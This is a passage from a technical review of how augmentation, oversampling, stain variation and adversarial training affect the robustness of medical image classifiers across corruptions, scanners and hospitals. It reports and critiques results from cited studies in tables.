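Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained all four kinds of network in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, although their main aim was to explain networks' decisions more clearly. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and a B-cos network, a variant that lets doctors trace each prediction back to parts of the image.

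Light augmentation shifted, rotated and stretched the X-rays and changed their gamma. Heavy augmentation also flipped half the images, blurred half, added Gaussian noise to half and sometimes added patches of black and white pixels. The researchers trained each version with and without oversampling, which here meant drawing the rarer class more often until both classes were equally common. These are the results for detecting pneumonia, averaged over 15 training runs, with AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

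| Augmentation | Oversampling | ResNet-50 AUC | ResNet-50 sensitivity | B-cos AUC | B-cos sensitivity | B-cos accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 83.7 | 56.4% | 83.5 | 54.1% | 83.0% |
| None | yes | 83.0 | 49.7% | 83.4 | 53.8% | 82.8% |
| Light | no | 83.3 | 55.6% | 84.3 | 55.9% | 82.2% |
| Light | yes | 83.1 | 49.9% | 84.6 | 61.8% | 81.8% |
| Heavy | no | 83.5 | 56.1% | 87.7 | 55.6% | 84.1% |
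| Heavy | yes | 83.3 | 50.6% | 86.7 | 74.8% | 80.5% |

In the B-cos network, oversampling barely changed sensitivity without augmentation, but raised it by 6 points with light augmentation and 19 with heavy. With both heavy augmentation and oversampling, sensitivity was 19.5 points higher than it would have been if their separate effects had added up. Two modified B-cos networks showed the same pattern.

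However, adding oversampling to heavy augmentation did not make the network better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. It lowered AUC by a point and accuracy by 3.6 points. The published scores imply that the share of flagged X-rays that showed pneumonia fell from about 68% to 55%. As with class balancing in general, most of the gain in sensitivity probably came from a lower effective cut-off for flagging an X-ray.

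The ordinary ResNet-50 did not benefit. Oversampling lowered its sensitivity by 5 to 7 points at every level of augmentation. Augmentation had almost no effect, which is surprising for a network trained with blur on half its images, so it is worth checking that the augmentation was active in those runs.

On a second dataset, with 14 possible findings per X-ray, oversampling did much more harm. It lowered the B-cos network's AUC from 84.1 to 73.5 without augmentation and from 92.3 to 75.2 with heavy augmentation. The sampling formula may be the cause. Each finding's weight is one divided by its number of images, with a minimum of 1/3, so all findings with three or more images get the same weight, however rare they are. An X-ray's weight is the sum of its findings' weights, so an X-ray with no findings would have a weight of zero and never appear in training, unless healthy X-rays had their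 own label.

Arya and colleagues only resized their test images, so all these results measure performance on clean images. Heavy augmentation includes blur and noise, but the study doesn't show whether it protected the networks against either, or whether oversampling affected any such protection.

### Does fresh augmentation prevent memorisation?

Memorisation could explain why oversampling affected the B-cos network only when the images were also augmented. Once a network classifies its training images correctly and confidently, they produce almost no loss, so drawing some of them more often changes little. If augmentation changes an image differently each time it is drawn, the network can't rely on an exact match, so the loss stays higher and the extra draws continue to influence training.

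In the earlier resampling example, the network trains on each blurred image about 200 times. Shifting an image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, as Arya and colleagues did, allows 65 × 65 = 4,225 positions. Few of the 200 copies would therefore be identical, even without rotation or noise, but they would all still come from the same patient.

The alterations need to be new each time an image is used. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, networks often fail on corrupted images because they have memorised a fixed set of augmentations. A developer who makes one altered copy of each rare image and reuses that copy may therefore gain little.

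A direct test would train six networks for the same number of steps. Three would train on images sampled at their natural frequency, and three would train with damaged images sampled more often. Within each set of three, one network would train without augmentation, one with a single fixed altered copy of each image, and one with a new alteration each time an image is drawn. All six would then be tested on clean and naturally damaged images from new patients.

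If memorisation is the problem, oversampling without augmentation should produce a large gap between accuracy on the repeated training images and accuracy on new damaged ones. Fresh alterations should shrink that gap more than fixed copies do, and their advantage should be larger with oversampling than without. The researchers should report AUC as well as sensitivity, because a shift in the cut-off could otherwise be mistaken for better learning.

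### Balanced classes and repainted skin

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) combines class balancing with targeted augmentation of skin images. A network can learn to treat the skin around a lesion as evidence for a diagnosis, for example if one diagnosis is more common in photographs of lighter skin. The method estimates where the lesion is from the parts of the image that influence an existing network. It keeps that area unchanged and replaces the rest with synthetic skin of another tone.

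They trained networks to separate melanomas from other lesions. To balance the classes, they left out most of the other lesions. The clean test set had 342 images, half of them melanomas, and a separate set had 100 images of darker-skinned patients from other sources:

| Training images | Melanomas / others | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | 774 / 6,224 | 74.3% | 82.0% |
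| Balanced originals | 774 / 774 | 84.8% | 64.0% |
| Balanced originals plus repainted copies of both classes | at least 1,548 / 1,548 | 83.6% | 66.0% |
| All originals plus repainted melanomas | 6,224 / 6,224 | 79.5% | 63.0% |

Repainting raised clean accuracy by about 5 points when the original classes were unbalanced, but not when they were already balanced. The interaction is −6.4 points, which shows a clear overlap between the effects of repainting and balancing the classes. This overlap results partly from the design, because on the full dataset the repainted melanomas also balanced the classes.

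Attia and Mukherjee tested background changes by placing each clean test lesion on a different synthetic background. Over five training runs, accuracy fell by an average of 8.2 points for the balanced network (from 82.7% to 74.5%) and 2.1 points for CAMEO (from 83.6% to 81.5%). In a related test with six skin tones, changing only the background reversed the balanced network's diagnosis 19.8% of the time and CAMEO's 5.4% of the time. The augmentation made the network much less sensitive to the background without measurably reducing clean accuracy.

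Balancing seems to have added little to that protection. An earlier version of the method, trained on unbalanced data with repainted backgrounds, reached the same 81.0% on swapped backgrounds as the main CAMEO network. Adding colour changes inside the lesion to that version gave 79.2%, a difference of about six images. Random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones worked as well as realistic ones, at 81.6%, but a flat colour gave only 56.4%.

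The test backgrounds came from the same process as the training backgrounds, which favours CAMEO. On real images of darker skin, the network trained on all the originals was 16 points more accurate than CAMEO, perhaps because balancing had discarded 5,450 images that covered a wider range of skin and lesions. This is a large difference, although the test set is small. Balancing had lowered accuracy by 18 points, and repainting recovered only 2 of them.

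CAMEO also did not reduce memorisation. Its accuracy was 15.9 points higher on training images than on the clean test set, compared with 13.3 for the balanced network. The gap was largest, at 19.6 points, for the network trained on about seven repainted copies of each melanoma. The method appears to make its copies before training, so these gaps fit the idea that fixed copies offer little protection. Attia and Mukherjee did not test noise or blur.

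### Thirteen corruptions in one scheme

A clinic's images can be distorted in many ways, so developers may want to train models for all of them at once. Kang, Chung and colleagues tried this with a method called RAMP in *Pre-Deployment Robustness Stress Testing for CT Segmentation Systems* (2026). The task was to outline organs in CT scans, not to diagnose disease.

RAMP first flips some scans and deforms them slightly, then changes their brightness and contrast. With a probability of 85%, it also applies two to four corruptions in a row, chosen from 13. They include several kinds of noise and blur, stripes, uneven brightness and lower resolution. Kang and colleagues compared RAMP with four other augmentation schemes, using the same network and training schedule. They trained on five organs in one dataset and also tested the networks on abdominal scans from another. These are the average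 Dice scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Five organs, clean | Five organs, corrupted | Abdominal scans, clean | Abdominal scans, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's usual augmentation | 0.874 | 0.610 | 0.923 | 0.633 |
| Intensity changes | 0.864 | 0.662 | 0.865 | 0.620 |
| Flips and deformation | 0.902 | 0.481 | 0.925 | 0.453 |
| Selected artefacts | 0.889 | 0.553 | 0.929 | 0.521 |
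| RAMP | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.859 | 0.789 |

RAMP scored about 0.06 lower than the usual augmentation on clean scans and about 0.15 higher on corrupted ones. By the break-even rule for augmentation, it raises the overall average on both datasets when more than about 29% of scans are distorted. It also prevented complete failures. Kang and colleagues took each five-organ scan's lowest score across 65 corrupted versions, and the test-set average of these lowest scores was 0.439 with RAMP and 0.001 with the usual augmentation. These gains were measured on the same 13 corruptions used to train RAMP.

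### Does covering more distortions weaken protection against each?

RAMP didn't win on every distortion. The next table compares it with whichever other scheme did best on each one, for the five organs:

| Distortion | Best other scheme | RAMP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.293 | 0.702 | +0.409 |
| Noise, blur and uneven brightness together | 0.379 | 0.669 | +0.290 |
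| Stripes | 0.582 | 0.770 | +0.188 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.610 | 0.700 | +0.090 |
| Low contrast | 0.830 | 0.800 | −0.030 |
| Motion blur | 0.876 | 0.797 | −0.079 |
| Speckle noise | 0.877 | 0.791 | −0.086 |
| Blur | 0.863 | 0.776 | −0.087 |
| None (clean scans) | 0.902 | 0.816 | −0.086 |

RAMP was behind by almost the same amount on blur, motion blur and speckle noise as on clean scans, and the same was true for the abdominal scans. At the strengths tested, these distortions hardly affected the best other schemes, so RAMP had little to protect against and its lower accuracy on clean scans carried over to the distorted ones. This doesn't show that training on noise or stripes weakened its protection against blur.

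If each image receives only one distortion, covering more distortions leaves fewer training images for each. With 13 corruptions and an 85% chance of applying one, each would affect about 6.5% of the training images. RAMP applies three on average, so each affects about 20%. That may be enough, since altering 20% of the training images gave most of the protection in the pneumonia experiment with mild blur. But applying several corruptions to the same image makes it harder to interpret. On the five-organ scans, the clean score fell from 0.857 when the program always applied one corruption to 0.833 with two, 0.756 with three and 0.733 with four.

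Kang and colleagues attribute the clean cost mainly to the corruptions. Their experiment on the parts of RAMP suggests that the flips and deformations matter too, but mostly in combination with the other changes:

| Training | Five organs, clean | Abdominal scans, clean |
|---|---|---|
| None of RAMP's augmentation | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Flips and deformation only | 0.908 | 0.937 |
| Intensity changes and corruptions | 0.878 | 0.930 |
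| All of RAMP | 0.786 | 0.868 |

For the five organs, flips and deformation cost 0.030 alone, and the other two parts together cost 0.060. If these costs added up, RAMP would score 0.848, but it scored 0.786. The interaction is −0.062, and on the abdominal scans it is −0.045. One possible reason is that flips make an organ's position less informative. The liver is normally on the right and the spleen on the left, so a network can use position when corruption hides an organ's texture. Random flips weaken that clue just when the network needs it most. (The clean scores for similar settings differ between the study's experiments, so comparisons are safest within one table.)

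Kang and colleagues also trained networks with one corruption left out at a time and report scores of 0.781 to 0.818 on the five organs. They conclude that RAMP protects against unfamiliar distortions, but these scores may come from clean scans. The network trained without salt-and-pepper noise has a score of 0.785, while the main RAMP network, which was trained on that noise, scored only 0.702 under it. If the 0.785 was also measured under that noise, the network handled the noise better without training on it, which would be odd.

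Researchers could test whether training on many distortions weakens protection against each one by training a specialist network for each distortion and comparing it with a network trained on all of them. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) trained such specialists on everyday photographs. Their method alternates between training the network to focus on the same areas in clean and corrupted copies of an image and ordinary training on both copies.

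Training for one corruption rarely harmed performance on the others. On CIFAR-10-C, performance worsened in only 7 of 210 pairs of training and test corruptions, and 6 of those involved networks trained for contrast changes. On ImageNet-C, about a third of the pairs worsened, but by an average of less than one point on the benchmark's relative error scale. Zhang, Wang and Zhao generated new corrupted copies throughout training on CIFAR-10 but reused one corrupted copy of each ImageNet photograph to save computation. This may have contributed to the difference.

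Clean error fell from 8.6% to between 6.1% and 7.5% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it stayed within 0.6 points of the original network's. These results suggest protections against different distortions are often compatible. But Zhang, Wang and Zhao did not use their method to train one network on all the corruptions, so they can't show how much protection such a network would lose.

### Clean, altered and adversarial images in one loss

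Instead of mixing altered images into the training set, a developer can show the network several versions of the same image and combine the errors in one loss. The simplest form adds the loss on an altered copy, *g*(*x*), to the loss on the clean image *x*:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,L(f(g(x)), y).$$

Here *y* is the correct label and *λ* sets how much the altered copy counts. With *λ* = 1, an error on the altered copy counts as much as one on the original.

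AugMix doesn't compare the altered copies with the label. Its loss requires the right answer on the clean image and similar predictions on the clean image and two altered copies:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),\, f(g_1(x)),\, f(g_2(x))\big).$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures disagreement. It averages the three sets of predicted probabilities to get *M*, then averages how far each set is from *M*:

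$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M).$$

Suppose a network gives a melanoma a probability of 90% in the clean photograph, 80% in one altered copy and 40% in another. The average is 70% and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is about 0.11. If the last prediction rises to 80%, the JSD falls to about 0.009. The JSD would be zero if all three predictions were 10%, even though all would be badly wrong, so the loss also needs the term that compares a prediction with the label.

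Martinez-Martinez and Brown (2022), in *RobustAugMix*, combined AugMix with adversarial training. Their loss replaces one of the altered copies with an adversarial copy, $x+\delta^*$:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x)),\, f(x+\delta^*)\big).$$

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, then changed the first term as well. Their method, RTDA, compares the label with the prediction on the adversarial copy instead of the clean image:

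$$L(f(x+\delta^*), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x)),\, f(x+\delta^*)\big).$$

The network therefore learns the clean image's label only indirectly, by matching its predictions on the clean and adversarial copies. This might reduce clean accuracy, as adversarial training often does.

### RTDA on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested RTDA on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They compared it with standard training, ordinary adversarial training, training with a loss on both clean and adversarial images, contrast augmentation, AugMix and RobustAugMix. They measured accuracy under attack and used the Brier score to compare predictions on clean images with predictions on images of altered contrast. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so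 lower is better. For a patient who has the disease, a prediction of 90% scores 0.01 and one of 40% scores 0.36.

| Images | Clean performance | Altered contrast | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | no loss of accuracy from methods using adversarial images | contrast augmentation and AugMix best | adversarial training 3 to 5 points ahead of RTDA under stronger attacks |
| Mammograms | losses with contrast augmentation, AugMix and RobustAugMix, but not RTDA | contrast augmentation best, RTDA next | RTDA best except under the strongest attacks |
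| Lung ultrasound | losses with AugMix, RobustAugMix, RTDA and adversarial training | AugMix and RobustAugMix ahead of RTDA | adversarial training best; under the strongest attack, RTDA above 70% and RobustAugMix about 30% |

The loss of performance on clean images varied by dataset. On mammograms, the two methods that used no adversarial images, contrast augmentation and AugMix, lost clean performance but handled high contrast better. AugMix trained on each original mammogram and two high-contrast copies, so two-thirds of its training images were altered. RTDA used one high-contrast copy and one adversarial copy, and had a better clean Brier score than either contrast augmentation or AugMix.

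On ultrasound, RTDA lost some clean accuracy, though its clean Brier score was still better than those of AugMix and RobustAugMix. The strength of the attacks used in training doesn't explain why only ultrasound showed this loss, because the limit on the size of the adversarial change was 0.3 for ultrasound, between 0.15 for mammograms and 2 for X-rays. The ultrasound networks also had to handle both low and high contrast, which required another altered copy of each image in the loss. Networks trained with contrast augmentation or with the loss on clean and adversarial images overfitted so badly on this dataset that the researchers left them out of the results.

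The combined methods were probably at some disadvantage, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues chose the training settings for the standard network and kept them for every other method. Gong did the same when comparing augmentations.

A bigger limitation is that contrast was the only natural distortion tested, and AugMix, contrast augmentation, RobustAugMix and RTDA had all used contrast changes in training. Their lead over standard and adversarial training therefore shows that they protect against a familiar distortion, but not whether they would protect against blur or a failing detector. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite an earlier X-ray study in which RobustAugMix resisted common noise without losing performance on clean images, though it became less robust to attacks.

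The results also don't show which patients are affected by the loss of clean accuracy. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, warn that adversarial training can widen performance gaps between classes. A small drop in average accuracy could therefore mean a large drop for a rare diagnosis. Class balancing might help, but RTDA's developers did not test it with RTDA.

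Studies of everyday photographs report similar conflicts. According to *AugRmixAT* (2022), methods that improve one kind of robustness often reduce another or make the network less accurate on clean images. Its training loss combines AugMix, adversarial images and MixUp-style blending to limit these trade-offs. *AugMax* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarially chosen combinations of augmentations. These produced such varied signals inside the network that the method needed a special normalisation layer. With that layer, it beat earlier methods on four corruption benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.5 points. Some of the interference between defences may therefore come from the network's design rather than from a conflict between the defences themselves.

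### Do the defences add up?

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested all four networks needed to measure an interaction on images of altered contrast: standard training, adversarial training, AugMix, and RobustAugMix, which combines the two defences. On X-rays, AugMix alone handled the change better than RobustAugMix, so adding adversarial images weakened its protection. Part of the reason may be that RobustAugMix trains on one altered copy of each image instead of two. A single type of distortion cannot show whether gains in robustness usually add up. Gains seem more likely to overlap when both defences correct the same weakness, as balancing and repainted melanomas did on clean skin images. Defences that correct different weaknesses may work better together. On everyday photographs, Ngnawe and colleagues (2022) report in *Robustmix* that a version of MixUp designed to make networks rely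 on coarse structure adds to the benefit of RandAugment.

There is better evidence that defences interfere with each other on clean images. RAMP's parts reduce clean accuracy more together than the sum of their separate reductions, and oversampling cancelled some of the AUC gained from heavy augmentation on chest X-rays. Another reason for caution is that a simpler method matched or beat RTDA under altered contrast on all three datasets. If a clinic has one main distortion and no reason to fear attacks, a single targeted defence may be enough. Adding a second makes sense if it corrects errors that remain after the first, and if the combined loss of clean accuracy, measured directly, is acceptable.

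## Do the gains hold for new hospitals and scanners?

Some gains hold, mainly when the defence simulates a real difference between hospitals, such as the colour of stained tissue. Robustness to synthetic noise or blur is by itself a poor guide to performance at a new hospital, because these corruptions change only one property of an image. A new hospital can differ in its scanners, tissue preparation, patients and labelling all at once.

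*Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) shows the size of these differences in prostate slides. Cancer appeared in 48% of the image tiles from a Dutch hospital and 23% of those from a Swedish one. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both would be correct in 89% of its cancer alerts at the first hospital but only 73% at the second. The researchers also estimated that 0.03% of labels were wrong in one set from Helsinki, compared with 17% in a set from the same hospital that six pathologists had annotated during routine work. Even a perfect classifier would appear to make many errors on the second set.

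In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) found that a gain on simulated hospitals can vanish at real ones. They recoloured tissue images to imitate five hospitals and trained a network, SICA, to give consistent predictions when stain colours change. On simulated hospitals left out of training, SICA's AUC averaged 90.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100), against 89.4 for the same network with ordinary stain augmentation. On 1,264 images of 150 patients from other institutions, SICA scored 50.2 and the network with ordinary augmentation scored 58.0, though both had reached about 95 on validation images from the original source.

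The new images had a higher magnification, so cells looked about twice as large. The healthy tissue also came from a different population, and staining, section thickness and cameras differed. Hua and Zhou mainly blame magnification. In a separate test, a fourfold change in magnification reduced the AUCs of all ten methods they compared to between 55 and 66. That makes their explanation plausible, but the new images differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

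### Effective robustness

A defended network may do better at a new hospital simply because it is a better classifier everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates this from robustness. They plotted the clean accuracy of many undefended networks against their accuracy on shifted images and fitted a curve, *β*. The effective robustness of a network *f* is

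$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{shifted}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{clean}(f)\big),$$

its accuracy under the shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts.

Suppose an undefended network scores 90% on clean images and 80% at a new hospital, and a defence raises these scores to 94% and 87%. The gain at the new hospital is 7 points. If undefended networks with 94% clean accuracy usually score 86% there, the defence's effective robustness is only 1 point. The hospital still benefits from all 7 points, but an undefended network with 94% clean accuracy would usually have provided 6 of them.

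Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks on everyday photographs under 213 conditions. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on a newly collected set of photographs (correlation 0.24), and effective robustness to adversarial attacks did not predict it (−0.05). A network can also have effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted images than an undefended one. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without the defence.

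Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, though it didn't always help. At best, it reduced the drop on the new photographs from 8.6 points to 7.5. Augmentation also did well on one set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, where a combination that included AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

These results are for networks from 2020. New photographs of familiar objects also differ from the originals in ways that are hard to describe or simulate. Differences between scanners are often easier to describe, so augmentation may transfer better in medicine.

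### The same slides on another scanner

The best way to isolate a scanner's effect is to scan the same slides again on another scanner. Miranda Ruiz, Lahrmann and colleagues (2023) did this with cervical tissue in *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability*. Their networks performed segmentation rather than diagnosis, deciding whether each small tile showed epithelium (the surface layer of the cervix). They trained the networks on 114 slides from one scanner, then tested them on 23 or 24 other slides, scanned normally, deliberately out of focus, and on two other scanner models from the same manufacturer.

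Their defence, stability training, penalises inconsistent predictions in the same way as TRADES, but with randomly distorted copies instead of worst-case ones. The distortions change colour, brightness, contrast and sometimes sharpness, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. These are the AUCs, with *α* = 1 for stability training:

| Training | Same scanner | Out of focus | XR scanner | S360 scanner |
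|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.986 | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| Augmentation, mild changes, no blur | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Stability training, mild changes, no blur | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.931 |
| Stability training, mild changes and blur | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.962 |
| Augmentation, strong changes, very little blur | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.932 |
| Stability training, strong changes and blur | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.956 |

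Both defences improved results on the new scanners. On the original scanner, mild changes barely lowered AUC, while strong ones lowered it by 0.008 or 0.009. Adding simulated blur to the mild version of stability training raised AUC by 0.020 on slides that were really out of focus, and by at least as much on the new scanners. Training on a synthetic corruption can therefore help with a real one that resembles it.

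Miranda Ruiz and colleagues conclude that stability training works better than augmentation, but this depends on how strong the distortions are. Ordinary augmentation did better on all three shifted sets when the distortions were mild and included no blur. Stability training did better with strong distortions, perhaps because the network always learns the label from a clean image. When the researchers first added blur to ordinary augmentation, AUC on the original scanner fell to 0.839, so they used much less blur in later runs. They also picked the best of seven stability-trained networks for each test set and compared it with a single undefended network, which biases the comparison in favour of stability training.

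Too large a penalty, *α* = 100, reduced AUC on out-of-focus slides to 0.867. The networks were trained on slides stained for one protein and also tested on two stains that mark immune cells. AUC on these was already 0.984 and 0.974 without a defence, which left little room for improvement.

### New laboratories and new hospitals

Pohjonen and colleagues tested a broader set of alterations. Their method, StrongAugment, applies two to five of them in a row to each image, with strengths drawn from wide ranges. They trained networks to recognise prostate cancer on slides from 30 Helsinki patients. They compared StrongAugment with TrivialAugment, which applies one random alteration, and with two versions of RandAugment, the standard one and one adapted to tissue stains.

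The methods performed similarly on several outside datasets. But on slides from Vancouver, networks trained with either version of RandAugment had AUCs of only 0.6 to 0.7, while those trained with StrongAugment did better. A developer who tested only on the other datasets would have missed this failure.

The researchers also prepared and scanned tissue from three new patients using four laboratories, three types of glass slide and two scanners, which produced 72 scanned slides. StrongAugment's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 of them, TrivialAugment's on 28 and the stain-adapted method's on 10. It was at least 0.03 lower in only one comparison. The smaller lead over the stain-adapted method suggests that imitating stain differences provides much of the benefit. Because the tissue came from only three patients, the experiment tests variation between laboratories and scanners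 much better than variation between patients.

Pohjonen and colleagues found that StrongAugment also protected against noise, embossing and JPEG compression, none of which it used in training. But every network in the study was trained with some augmentation, so the results don't show how much StrongAugment improves on standard training or how much accuracy it loses on clean images.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, provide that comparison. They trained networks to find tumours in lymph-node tissue from three hospitals and tested them on a hospital left out of training. Their targeted augmentation randomly varied the colours of the two standard stains:

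| Training | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| CutMix | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| MixUp | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Stain colour changes | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Stain augmentation did not reduce clean accuracy here. It beat RandAugment by 1.8 points on the training hospitals and by 15.2 at the new one, so better general accuracy is unlikely to explain its lead there. The table has too few networks to calculate effective robustness properly. The gain is consistent with the improvement from colour matching on datasets with real shifts.

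Pretraining shrinks the benefit of augmentation. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, stain augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%, while accuracy at the training hospitals fell from 99.5% to 99.4%.

Gao and colleagues also explain why more images from the same hospitals may not help. Hospitals differ in many ways, and with only three in the training set, some differences will match the diagnosis by chance. In a simplified model with unlimited images, they proved that the extra error at new hospitals is at least proportional to

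$$1 - \frac{D}{p},$$

where *D* is the number of training hospitals and *p* the number of features that vary between hospitals. With 505 such features, as in their simulation, this factor is 0.99 for three hospitals and still 0.80 for 100. Targeted augmentation randomises the 500 uninformative features, which leaves only five to learn from. Flips leave all 505 in place, and so in this model they don't lower the error. Randomising everything would also be a mistake, because some differences are useful. One training hospital, for instance, had more patients with later-stage cancer, which affects how tumours look.

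### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Hospital and diagnosis can be linked for reasons other than chance. For example, a cancer centre may supply most of the malignant slides and a general hospital most of the benign ones. A network can then score well by recognising the hospital.

Pathology foundation models are large networks, pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images, whose features developers reuse for many tasks. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test of such models on prostate cancer, earlier researchers could use these features to predict which hospital an image came from with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models they examined. That earlier work, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced errors in classifying cancers to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

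Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested six foundation models as the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides got stronger. They used four sets of slides, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed but changed which hospital supplied the slides for each diagnosis. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was always 0 in the test slides.

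Suppose hospital A supplies 75 malignant and 25 benign slides, and hospital B supplies 25 malignant and 75 benign, so V is 0.5. A network that only recognises the hospital is 75% accurate on slides with this mix, but 50% accurate once hospital and diagnosis are no longer linked. When V is 1, the same two accuracies are 100% and 50%, and no test on similarly linked slides can reveal the problem.

Balanced accuracy generally fell as V rose, but it also depended heavily on the model. A classifier for telling apart two types of breast cancer averaged 88.8% over the range of V when it used the model CONCH and 61.7% when it used KAIKO.

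Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, which estimates each hospital's effect on the features and removes it. The average score fell in 34 of 48 comparisons and rose in 14. One likely reason is that ComBat can't easily separate a hospital's effect from the disease's when most malignant slides come from one hospital.

### Which defences could break the link?

Group balancing could remove the link, as in the earlier example of the portable X-ray machine. With V at 0.5, it would draw A's benign slides and B's malignant ones three times as often. It can't work when V is 1, because two of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis have no slides.

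Stain augmentation leaves the link in the data but makes the hospital harder to recognise, so it can help even when V is 1. It won't hide other clues to the hospital, such as sharpness or compression, unless the developer varies those too.

Adding noise or blur to training images barely changes their average colour, so the network can still use colour differences between hospitals. Suppose slides from one hospital are redder by 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each pixel changes the average redness of a 224 × 224 tile by only about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the difference between hospitals. Noise or blur augmentation could help if the hospitals differed mainly in noise or sharpness.

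Removing colour completely could discard evidence of disease. Hua and Zhou reached an AUC of 72.5 on their simulated hospitals using only summary statistics of colour. Converting every image to one standard palette gave their network AUCs of 82.7 to 88.3, depending on the method, compared with 89.4 from random stain changes.

A newer approach fine-tunes the foundation model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures how much the similarity between images reflects biology rather than the hospital they came from. In one model, Phikon-v2, similar images had been grouped by hospital rather than by the presence of cancer. Fine-tuning reversed this, even though the fine-tuning data included no images from the five hospitals tested.

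Average scores on slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6, so clean performance didn't drop overall, although a few models got slightly worse on some other benchmarks. Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company that released two of the models, note that the index doesn't directly measure how well a diagnostic classifier performs after a shift. Repeating Carretero's experiment with the fine-tuned models would help to measure that.

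### What would a fair test need?

A fair test trains the same network with and without the defence, tunes both equally, and compares them on clean images and on images from outside hospitals. It also includes distortions that the defence did not use in training. None of these four studies has every part for diagnosis:

| Study | Undefended network | Clean result | Real change | Distortion left out of training |
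|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | yes | yes | one new hospital | not tested |
| Miranda Ruiz and colleagues (segmentation) | yes | yes | two scanners, poor focus | blur, in some runs |
| Pohjonen and colleagues | no | only against other augmentations | several hospitals, laboratories and scanners | noise, embossing, JPEG |
| Hua and Zhou | no, the baseline used stain augmentation | yes | one outside collection | magnification |

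Testing a classifier on clean images can't replace testing it under other conditions. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* reports that, among classifiers for a genetic feature of bowel cancer, robustness to staining variation was only partly related to overall performance.

Where possible, the test should also introduce changes in stages. Rescanning the same slides isolates the effect of the scanner. Sending tissue from the same patients to several laboratories adds differences in slide preparation, and the last stage adds new patients. If performance falls only at the last stage, more colour augmentation is unlikely to fix it.

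Another useful comparison is a network trained with a few slides from the new setting. In a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, adding a small number of slides with varied staining made foundation models more robust. If a clinic can supply such slides, a more complicated defence should outperform this approach to justify its use.

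To estimate how well a gain will hold at a new hospital, the number of hospitals tested matters more than the number of images. Across all the images from their five simulated hospitals, Hua and Zhou estimated SICA's advantage over the simpler network at 1.15 points of AUC, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 2.27. When they treated each hospital as a single observation to estimate the advantage at another hospital, they got 0.49 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.5. More images from the same five hospitals would do little to narrow the second interval.
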